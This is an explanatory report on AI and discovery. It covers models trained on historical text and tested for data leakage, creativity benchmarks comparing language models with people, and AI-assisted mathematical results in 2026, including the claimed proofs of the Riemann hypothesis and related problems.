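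Leakage is hard to measure. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and computed how improbable each event's description was under each model, in bits per byte of text. Events after the cutoff were more improbable under historical models, while a modern model, Llama 3.1, showed little change across the centuries. Talkie showed the same pattern on almost 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, with improbability rising steeply after 1930. These tests show that the cutoff works on average, but they could miss a single leaked passage that matters for the Einstein test. A 300-token paragraph on curved space would be one part in 180 million of TypewriterLM's corpus, far too little to show up in a curve of average improbability, and could still be the source of a correct answer.

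### What a small model's failure is worth

Luo and colleagues also gave several models multiple-choice science questions like those in school tests. The questions come from a benchmark also called ARC but unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. Most have four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
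| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than chance on the harder questions. The test is somewhat unfair to the historical models because its questions use modern wording and facts. But a model at this level would fail to find relativity whatever the merits of its training method, as nearly every person would. Hla's result is therefore almost no evidence of what a model of today's largest size could do under the same cutoff. A clean success by a small model would have been strong evidence, which is the main reason for trying.

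The supply of old text, as well as money, limits the size of these models. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times Talkie's corpus. The old text is also the wrong kind for the purpose. Books make up more than 99 percent of TypewriterLM's corpus, and Royal Society scientific papers 0.13 percent. The corpus is all in English, but Planck published in German, and the mathematics Einstein needed for general relativity appeared in a 1900 paper in French by Ricci and Levi-Civita. A serious attempt would need physics and mathematics journals in several languages, and probably also a lot of training on generated reasoning problems, chosen so that they don't hint at the answer.

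In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a design that removes some of the other defects. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough without telling the builders in advance which one. The system gets a curated collection of everything known up to that point and nothing later, and can run only experiments that were possible at the time. Keeping the target secret stops builders from preparing specifically for relativity, which is now the expected target. However, the design may require a new model for each date.

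A fair test would also need questions whose historical answer was ordinary, such as the drift of Uranus, which, unlike Mercury's, did not require new physics. A system that proposes new physics for every anomaly would be right about Mercury by luck, so examiners should include both kinds of question without saying which is which. Judges should not reward answers for resembling modern textbooks, but could check a proposed theory against the evidence of its own day. For general relativity, that would mean deriving Mercury's leftover drift with no constant adjusted to fit. Because this check does not depend on knowing Einstein's answer, it wouldn't matter much if the system had made ten thousand attempts.

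Some researchers do not rely on a training cutoff. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles that leave out the technical terms, and ask ordinary language models to solve them. This lets them test the strongest models, but a model may still recognise a famous idea.

When a model produces a result that nobody had published, no cutoff or disguise is needed to rule out copying, although the ideas behind the result may still come from the training text. Mullainathan made that distinction in the *Nature* feature when discussing an AI disproof, in May 2026, of an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that he called it a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions and was more than brute-force search, but saw it as joining ideas already in the mathematical literature. He would judge such systems by how simple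 their theories are and how much they explain, as well as by accuracy. The orbit model predicted well but fails on simplicity and explanation, because it has a separate law for each planetary system.

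## Creativity tests: generative models compared with people

Researchers can trace an idea to its source when they know a model's training data, but so far only in small models. Creativity tests give leading general-purpose models tasks that psychologists designed for people, without tracing where the models' ideas come from. Because one model can take every test, the results bear mainly on the breadth claim.

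### What the tests measure

In the alternate uses task, people list unusual uses for a common object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gives the example of a brick, for which building a house is a typical answer and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one. Raters judge how original the answers are, and many studies also count the answers and the different kinds of use they include.

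The divergent association task is quicker to mark. People write ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and software keeps the first seven valid ones. It converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words with related meanings get similar lists. The score is

100 × the average of (1 − cos(a, b)) over all pairs of words a and b,

where cos(a, b) is near 1 for closely related words and near 0 for unrelated ones. Seven words make 21 pairs. A list with both "cat" and "dog" loses points on that pair, and a score of 79 means that the average similarity was 0.21.

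In story tasks, the writer starts from a few required words or an outline. Experts then answer set questions about the story, such as whether the ending works, or software measures how much the meaning varies between parts of the text. In metaphor tasks, the writer makes a comparison, such as saying what time is like.

Apart from the expert questions, most of these scores measure divergent thinking, the stage at which people produce many ideas before choosing one. They are a much weaker measure of whether the ideas are good.

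### Ten unrelated words

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people on the word task. Each model answered 500 times. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Gemini Pro scored about level with it. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, lifted GPT-4's average to 85.6, above the scores of 72 percent of the people. But in a longer list of models released from January 2023 to June 2025, none reached the average of the higher-scoring half of the people.

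The average of the top half is a fairly demanding bar. If scores follow a bell curve, it lies above about 79 percent of everyone, so a model could beat three people in four and still fall short. The comparison also favours people because Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues picked the top half by its scores on the same test, and some of those people scored well by luck and would do worse on a second try. A user could also ask a model for twenty lists and keep the best.

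The results depend heavily on the setup. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 outscored 96 percent of people when it always chose the most probable word. They also found that choosing words more randomly helped other models but not GPT-4, the opposite of what Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues saw.

*Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports another large comparison. According to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), it covered 10,000 people and 200,000 model answers, and both averaged about 79. Haipeng Shen thinks this makes sense, since the models learned from people. People's scores ranged from about 35 to 95, and models' from about 70 to 85. Random samples of 1,000 words contained 577 different words for people and 181 for models. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found the same kind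 of repetition. GPT-4 Turbo put "ocean" in more than 90 percent of its lists, while the most common human choice, "car", appeared in 1.4 percent.

Part of this contrast comes from the study design. Collecting 500 lists from one model is more like testing one person 500 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, than like testing 500 people. Psychologists can't run that experiment on a person, so nobody knows how often someone would write "ocean" under those conditions.

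A more serious problem is that the test may not measure creativity in machines at all. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, drew nouns at random from a dictionary database and scored them like any other answer. No family of models beat the random lists at any temperature. Most families also scored higher when the prompt told them to maximise the test score. People's scores on the word task correlate with their scores on other creativity tests, presumably because it takes some skill to escape one's own associations, but a random number generator has no associations to escape. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had found that models scored higher with the real instructions than when asked for any ten words, but this shows only that the models understood the task.

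Nakajima and colleagues propose adding a cue word, so that the ten nouns must differ from one another and still relate to the cue, which penalises random words. Gemini 2.0 Flash's nouns for "unity" included "fragmentation", "coalition" and "harmony". Smaller model families generally did best on this version, while the more advanced ones stayed close to the cue and varied less. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that the training that makes models more helpful also makes them more conventional, but they did not test this.

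### Stories and pictures

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also had models write haikus and film synopses and measured how widely the meaning ranged in each text. Human writing scored higher than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. The human texts, unlike the human word lists, probably came from practised writers. On a second measure, which rewards text that is hard to compress, the models' synopses scored higher than the human ones, so the ranking depends on the measure. In an earlier study that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite, experts judged stories against a creative-writing rubric, and professional writers' stories passed its tests three to ten times as often as the models' stories.

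Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon ran a stricter comparison in 2025. Writers with graduate training in fiction, along with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers then compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. When the models worked from prompts alone, expert readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while ordinary readers were divided. After the team fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, the experts preferred the model's excerpts, by a wide margin for style and a smaller one for quality.

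The reversal matters for the dispute over existing methods because more training on suitable data changed the experts' verdict, with no new kind of system. But the task was to imitate another writer, and a few hundred words are too few to test whether a writer can sustain a plot. The result is good evidence of a narrow ability in prose style.

People outperformed generative models more clearly in making pictures. Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, showed 27 visual artists and 26 other people a set of 12 abstract figures. The participants imagined pictures based on each figure and chose which to draw. A version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on the human drawings, worked from the same figures. It received only a general prompt in one condition and a prompt that also included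 a participant's idea in the other. The study produced 1,000 images, which 255 people rated without knowing their origin.

Artists scored highest, followed by non-artists, the model with human ideas and the model on its own. On the combined creativity scale, the unaided model trailed the artists by 0.97 and the model with human ideas trailed them by 0.51. Human ideas closed nearly half the gap and left the model statistically level with the non-artists. The benefit of human ideas may reflect the setup more than AI in general, since an image generator has no separate step for thinking of a subject. A language model could have supplied ideas, but Rondini and colleagues did not try that combination. They also tested only one image model, of a type that dates from 2023.

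### One creative ability or many

Separate tests of words, stories and pictures don't show whether a model that does well on one will do well on the others. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) examined this question in *AGC-Bench*. They screened 3,101 papers, found 497 creativity benchmarks, and converted enough of them into a common format to test 83 models on 67 text datasets. The datasets cover six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, storytelling, figurative language, and humour. Each model answered up to 50 items per dataset, with its extended reasoning switched off by default. For each dataset, the team calculated how many standard deviations each model scored above or below the average of the 83, then averaged each model's figures within each domain.

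Models that did well in one domain tended to do well in the others. Factor analysis measures how much of this pattern a single underlying quantity could explain. It starts from the table of correlations between the six domains. Each domain correlates perfectly with itself and so contributes 1 to the variance, for a total of 6. The analysis then finds the weighted combination of domains that varies most from model to model. The variance of this combination is the first eigenvalue, which would be 6 if all the domains were perfectly correlated and close to 1 if they were uncorrelated. In random tables of the same size, it stayed below about 1.5 in 95 percent of trials.

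The first eigenvalue was 4.89 out of a possible 6, so one factor accounts for 81.5 percent of the variance. If every pair of the six domains had the same correlation r, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 5r, so r would be about 0.78. Beaty and colleagues call the factor C, by analogy with g, the general factor in human intelligence tests.

They argue that C is related to intelligence but separable from it. Models' overall creativity scores correlated at 0.55 with reasoning, measured with letter puzzles in scrambled alphabets, and at 0.62 with general knowledge. After they subtracted the part of each domain score that the letter puzzles predicted, one factor still accounted for 76.8 percent of the remaining variance.

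A common factor across models does not mean that any one model is creative in every domain. The 83 models ranged from small open ones to the largest companies' flagships, and they differed in size, data and training budget. Suppose a model's score in each domain is its general quality plus an independent deviation specific to that domain. If general quality accounts for 78 percent of the variance between models in each domain, every pair of domains will correlate at 0.78 and the first eigenvalue will be 4.9, even if there is no specifically creative ability. The data fit this account quite well, since the creativity score correlated at 0.77 with a broad index of model intelligence. Subtracting the letter puzzles is a weak control because one kind of puzzle captures only part of a model's general quality. Subtracting the broad index from every domain score would be a much harder test.

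Many of the datasets would also reward general quality. Most of those in the release score answers with a formula, such as exact match or word overlap with a reference answer, and an answer that matches a reference is not new.

The factor also does not measure how good the 83 models are. Correlations depend only on how models compare with one another, so the eigenvalue would still be 4.89 if every model's humour score were 30 points lower. The best models did not lead in every domain. Kimi K2.5 came first in problem solving but missed the top five in every other domain.

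Beaty and colleagues give two more arguments that their benchmark measures more than general quality. In one experiment, telling 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised their scores about four times as much as switching on reasoning did in another ten models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because software scored those answers for novelty and diversity, which the instruction asks for. The second argument is stronger. Models with high creativity scores also agreed more closely with people about how creative other answers were, even after the researchers controlled for reasoning and knowledge.

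### Models and people on the same five tasks

Beaty and colleagues gave 201 people and 80 models the same five tasks: alternate uses, scientific ideas, design problems, metaphors and short stories. They measured consistency across tasks with a statistic called alpha, which is 0 when scores on the tasks are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.64 for models and 0.42 for people, so creative ability was more general in the models.

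Neither alpha is high. For five tasks, alpha equals 5r / (1 + 4r), where r is the average correlation between two tasks. The alphas imply an r of about 0.26 for models and 0.13 for people, far below the 0.78 for whole domains. Models' rankings also changed a great deal between the two sets of tests. Ministral 8B, a small model, ranked 69th of the 80 on the main benchmark and 3rd on the five tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 14th to last.

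The top person scored 0.65 standard deviations above the average, and the top model, Kimi K2, scored 0.53. A lead of 0.12 by one person out of 201 is small, and the study predates GPT-6 Astra. Both linked bricks to phones. One of the person's uses for a brick was explaining to one's parents why an old phone no longer works, and Kimi K2 suggested a brick as a phone for people on a digital detox.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, had reported results that seemed to contradict a general factor. They tested 17 models on eight tasks in divergent thinking, creative writing, and logical reasoning (coding and mathematics). Different measures from the same task usually correlated, but a model's results in one domain did little to predict its results in another. Measures of novelty barely correlated, even with each other. The correlation between writing surprising stories and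 finding unusual solutions to coding problems was −0.25. The largest models led in writing and logic but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking.

The two studies may be compatible, because Hou and colleagues correlated individual measures, while Beaty and colleagues first averaged about 11 datasets per domain. Averaging reduces the effect of each dataset's peculiarities. If every pair of datasets has a correlation of r across models, the averages of two separate groups of 11 will have a correlation of 11r / (1 + 10r), so an r of only 0.24 gives 0.78. That 0.24 is close to the 0.26 from the five tasks that people also took. A strong general factor can therefore coexist with weak correlations between individual tasks, and a model's overall rank predicts its average over many creative tasks much better than its score on any one of them.

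### The same idea many times over

A model can also give good answers that are nearly all alike. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some after seeing ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative and better written, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were also more alike than the stories people wrote unaided. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* describes the same pattern in stories that models write alone, which can seem creative individually but are very similar as a group.

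Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured this sameness on 100 open-ended requests of the kind users send to chatbots. They collected 50 answers per request from each of 25 models and compared embeddings of whole answers. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

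Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, which they now describe only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used the same team's data to measure a more relevant baseline, the similarity between answers that give different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the pairs that Jiang and colleagues counted exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

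Nobody knows how often people would say "river". The comparison is ancient, so a model that repeats it may be accurately reflecting human taste. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot with paid volunteers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models for ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts, such as a request for a riddle or for the best car to buy. A classifier counted how many answers differed in a way that would matter to the user, so a story with the same plot and new names did not count as different. The classifier agreed with human judgement 79 percent of the time. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten and Claude 3 Opus 2.04. Eight members of the research team also wrote answers to 100 of the prompts, and these varied more than those of most models,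 although all eight people worked or studied at the same university.

Larger models often gave less varied answers. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters averaged 6.74 distinct answers, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion averaged 3.20. The larger model usually gave the better single answer, but it lost this advantage when the user kept asking for alternatives.

Developers have tried to restore variety by changing how software picks words. Min-p sampling, for example, discards any word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's probability, which allows a very high temperature without producing nonsense. Jiang and colleagues found that it reduced extreme repetition, but 61 percent of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that training must change too. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampler is little evidence about other methods,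 especially since a reanalysis of data from min-p's original human trials found no gain in diversity.

Changing the prompt does more to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling images, or to work out what most models would write and then write something else. The answers spread out much further in the embedding space, and among answers that could be sorted by idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance, so much of the extra variety may be in the wording. Zhang and colleagues had success with a simpler technique, showing the model its earlier answers and requiring a different one.

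Repetition matters for discovery as well as style. A system that proposes candidates to an automatic checker gains nothing from testing the same idea fifty times, so it needs a way to remember what it has tried.

### Who marks the answers

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model as judge, and such judges tend to favour machine writing. In the picture study, people rated human drawings clearly above the model's, but GPT-4o's scores were higher overall and did not differ significantly between the two groups. Beaty and colleagues checked for the same bias on 718 short stories from an earlier study, which people and two AI judges had rated from 1 to 5. AGC-Judge is the scoring model they trained for their own benchmark.

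| Rater | Stories by people | Stories by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2.93 | 2.94 |
| GPT judge from the original study | 3.09 | 3.92 |
| AGC-Judge | 2.47 | 2.98 |

On the five shared tasks, AGC-Judge gave models an average of 33.5 points out of 50 and people 22.1. Telling the judge about the bias and which answers came from people cut the gap from 11.4 points to 7.4. The main benchmark uses three judges from different companies and corrects statistically for how strict each one is, but this can't remove a bias that all three share. The bias matters most when models are compared with people. It probably does less harm in comparisons between models, though it could still favour whichever model writes most like the judge.

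Software that measures distance between embeddings doesn't have this bias, but it rewards random words. Hou and colleagues add that novelty can only be measured against a reference set, and that recent models may look more original against an old set because they know newer text. They checked their judges against people and kept only the measures on which human annotators reached at least moderate agreement. Those annotators were computer scientists, though, not writers or creativity researchers.

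Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, found that models beat the average person on divergent thinking in most independent comparisons. The advantage shrinks when researchers fix in advance how many ideas each side may offer. The classic tasks are also decades old, so the training data of commercial models may include them along with sample answers. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the measured advantages as upper limits until someone repeats the comparisons with unpublished tasks.

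Some test items are odd. In one of AGC-Bench's metaphor datasets, the model has to turn a literal sentence into a metaphor, but the published example, "I wrestled with this decision for years", already contains a metaphor.

Beaty and colleagues acknowledge that transformational creativity, which in Boden's scheme means changing the rules, remains harder to assess. Every item on these tests has a task and a scoring method fixed in advance. In the comparison with people, an automatic filter also removed answers it classified as off-task, and it would probably have removed a reply saying that the question was the wrong one to ask.

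## Discoveries in mathematics and science

When an AI system produces a result that nobody had published, it is still an open question how much of the work people did and whether the ideas are new as well as the result. These questions are easiest to answer for the earliest discovery systems, because people had to write down almost everything they contributed.

### Propose, check, repeat

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in December 2023, worked on problems such as choosing as many points as possible from a grid without getting three on a line. The grid has three positions along each dimension, and lines wrap around at the edges. In two dimensions, the grid has nine points, and at most four can be chosen. In four dimensions, the problem is equivalent to finding the most cards in the game Set that can lie on the table without containing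 a set, which is 20. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and nobody knows the maximum.

FunSearch used a language model to search for large sets of points with no three in a line. People wrote most of the program that built each set. It went through the points in order of priority, kept each one that did not complete a line, and counted the points it kept. The language model wrote only the short function that gave each point its priority. FunSearch put two of the better functions so far into a prompt and asked for an improved version. It ran each new function, discarded those that crashed, and stored the rest with their scores for later prompts. With around a million attempts per run, only 4 of 140 runs found a set of 512 points, which beat the previous record of 496.

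The answer was a program that people could read and learn from. In a related search, the mathematicians on the team noticed that the model's winning code treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They built that symmetry into the search and got an even better result.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, edits whole programs and can work toward several scores at once. It found a new way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which multiplies 2 by 2 matrices in 7 multiplications instead of 8, takes 49 when applied twice. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about three quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. In each case someone had to provide a starting program and a scoring program, and so had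 to know what a better answer would look like.

Proofs fit this loop less well, because a half-finished proof has no score. A set of 500 points is better than one of 496, but an argument with one gap may be nearly right or hopeless. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, can check only the pieces that are complete. A system that proves hard theorems therefore needs some way to judge which unfinished approaches deserve more work, whether through its own training or with help from a person.

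Translating proofs into Lean used to be a bottleneck. According to The Indian Express, Thomas Hales estimated the effort of formalising his proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, at about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Claude was translating an existing proof, but the result meant that machines could now check proofs written by machines.

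### Two counterexamples

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Square grids give many such pairs, especially if the unit is a well-chosen distance longer than the grid spacing. A point in a large grid has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because going 3 across and 4 up takes you as far as going 5 across. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than such grids, so that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI reasoning model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like n raised to a fixed power above 1.

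The Indian Express' *When machines do math* reports that nine outside mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, verified the model's construction and wrote it up. Will Sawin of Princeton then sharpened it. The model supplied the construction, but people posed the question and wrote the explanation that others read.

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches areas near each point. For this map it equals 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), undoes it. Keller conjectured that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a polynomial inverse exists. On a Sunday in July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample.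 Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* says the company's top model had found it that day. Alpöge credited the model, Claude Fable 5, as a collaborator, but it is unclear from this how much he steered it.

Anyone with a computer algebra program can easily check a counterexample like this by multiplying out the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. On its own, though, the counterexample is fairly hard to learn from, because it shows that a pattern fails without showing what is true instead. In the Indian Express article, a mathematician makes a related point that AI excels at sifting possibilities inside a framework, but some of the deepest advances come from framing the problem differently. Whether AI can do that reliably was still an open question that summer.

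### Navier–Stokes and the October release

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems. One is to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite, from a smooth start. The institute's rules allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI solved that version. Hindustan Times reports that on 1 September the company began using a powerful model and millions of dollars' worth of computing on a batch of mathematical problems. A week later it announced the proof, which took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's September report. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

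Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in a preprint that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof, according to Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. This makes it unusually hard to say what idea made the proof work. The Lean proof passes, so the theorem still stands, but readers cannot assume that the written proof explains the argument the computer accepted. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution of the problem, which needs no outside force, Understanding AI reports.

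OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much larger, with 722 AI-written manuscripts in 372 families of results. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. Of the 719 main results that remained, 300 had Lean proofs. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose account Torres summarises, noted that most of the results came from a single prompt, so people did little beyond choosing the question. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, quotes Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, as saying that one of these proofs would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal.

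The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns networks in which every point needs a colour, and every link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by trying each colour at one point and following the links. But Khot conjectured that, with enough colours available, telling a network where 99 percent of the rules can hold from one where only 1 percent can is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard too. In his October post *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had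 worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

In another of the October proofs, OpenAI's model established the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error in a smooth formula for estimating how many primes lie below any number x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000. Roughly, if none of the points where Bernhard Riemann's zeta function equals zero has a real part above θ, the error grows no faster than x^θ. Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 makes θ equal to ½, which gives a million when x is a trillion. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that some fixed θ below 1 will do. If θ were ¾, the figure for a trillion would be a billion. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

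Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told Hindustan Times that this result was a "colossal shock" and that he had never expected to see it in his lifetime. But researchers who analyzed the 199-page paper found many familiar ideas in it. Keating said people had toyed with them but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. In Boden's terms this is combinational creativity, though combining the ideas was evidently very hard.

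### The Riemann hypothesis

Claude had already failed once at the full hypothesis, when a non-mathematician asked an unreleased version to attempt it in August 2026. It tried about 650 ideas and produced a new result on the distribution of primes, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

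On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a wider version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. He withheld Claude's prose version, which was more than 250,000 pages long, because he considered it unreadable.

Checking the proof took a day. A Lean proof can mislead if the code proves a subtly different statement or exploits a bug in the checker. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers isolated the standard definition of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several checkers then accepted the proof. Programmers have written Lean's small core in several programming languages, and one version is unlikely to share another's bug, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check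 new results*. Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo and found that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Alpöge gave Claude a good deal of guidance. He had planned since his student days to work on the problem and had learned the tools it might need. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that Steven Strogatz, a Cornell mathematician, compared the pair to a very skilful jockey on a really fast horse. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge says that he came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, that he guided Claude to the right place to try it, and that Claude then outpaced him. He has not published his prompts or his computing budget, and he says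 that he does not yet understand all the mathematics in the proof.

The expert may not account for all of the difference between August and November, because Claude may also have improved in those three months. Part of the starting point also came from another company's model, since Alpöge's timeline of the work starts with a determinant in OpenAI's October release. The timeline ends 41 days later, on 16 November.

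The argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The easier problem is about counting points on curves in finite number systems. To limit the number of points, Stepanov's method builds a polynomial of low degree that has a zero at each point, with each zero counting many times. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere can't have more zeros than its degree, so if it has degree d and its zeros at N points each count m times, N is at most d/m. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and each zero counts 10 times, there are at most 100 points.

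Whether a zero repeats many times depends on a function's derivatives, and Alpöge notes that the equivalent for whole numbers would be something like differentiating them. He and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift in a chain standing in for one more repetition of the zero. Claude suggested using √X lifts to handle the primes up to X, which would mean a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion. Alpöge picked out this step to astonish his colleagues.

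*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate limits how large a certain sum over primes can get across very long ranges. Standard analysis then shows that a zero of the zeta function to the right of ½ would eventually push the sum over that limit. Any nontrivial zero to the left of ½ would have a mirror image to the right, so there are none on the left either. Anything new in the proof must therefore be mostly in the estimate.

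People began working to understand that part within days. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, rewrote the 17 million lines as about 76,000. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes Rubinstein's 15-step explanation of the basic argument. A central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. The simplest case is a whole number divisible by 2^100, which must be either zero or at least 2^100, so proving that it is smaller than 2^100 proves that it is zero. The full proof uses a far more elaborate version. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still relies on the Lean proof for 13 statements, and Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation that leaves out one arithmetic bound. By early December, people had readable accounts of nearly everything except the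 hardest part.

### How new the ideas are

In March 2026 the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis because they were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. If they were right, the proof is evidence of a kind of creativity that many people thought current AI lacked.

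The proof seems to meet the second condition. It joins Stepanov's method to theta lifts and the arithmetic of elliptic curves, and Root.cz calls that link to the primes surprising. The first condition is much harder to judge. At first glance Keating thought the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Kakaes quoted, said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds more like combining existing work on an enormous scale. James Maynard of Oxford said it was too early to tell how much was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the code, said "we just don't know what the proof is".

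Opinions on the originality of the year's other results show no simple trend. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan saw some small new abstractions in the Erdős counterexample of May, but mostly a combination of known ideas. In October, Keating recognised familiar ideas in one proof, while Moshkovitz saw a completely new construction in another from the same release. Problems differ in what they require, so the same system can appear to combine known ideas on one problem and invent new ones on another. The opinions also carry unequal weight, because Moshkovitz has long expertise in the field of the proof being judged, while Keating's remark about the Riemann proof was a first impression of code without an explanation.

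In Boden's scheme, a proof that uses only the standard axioms counts as exploration, however strange it is. But mathematicians rarely change the axioms. What they call a new concept is usually a definition, which can reorganise a subject without adding to the rules. A better sign of a new concept is that people can use it elsewhere. Some early evidence of this came on 29 November, when the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of a wider family of number systems, although its version assumes three outside theorems that nobody has yet formalised in Lean.

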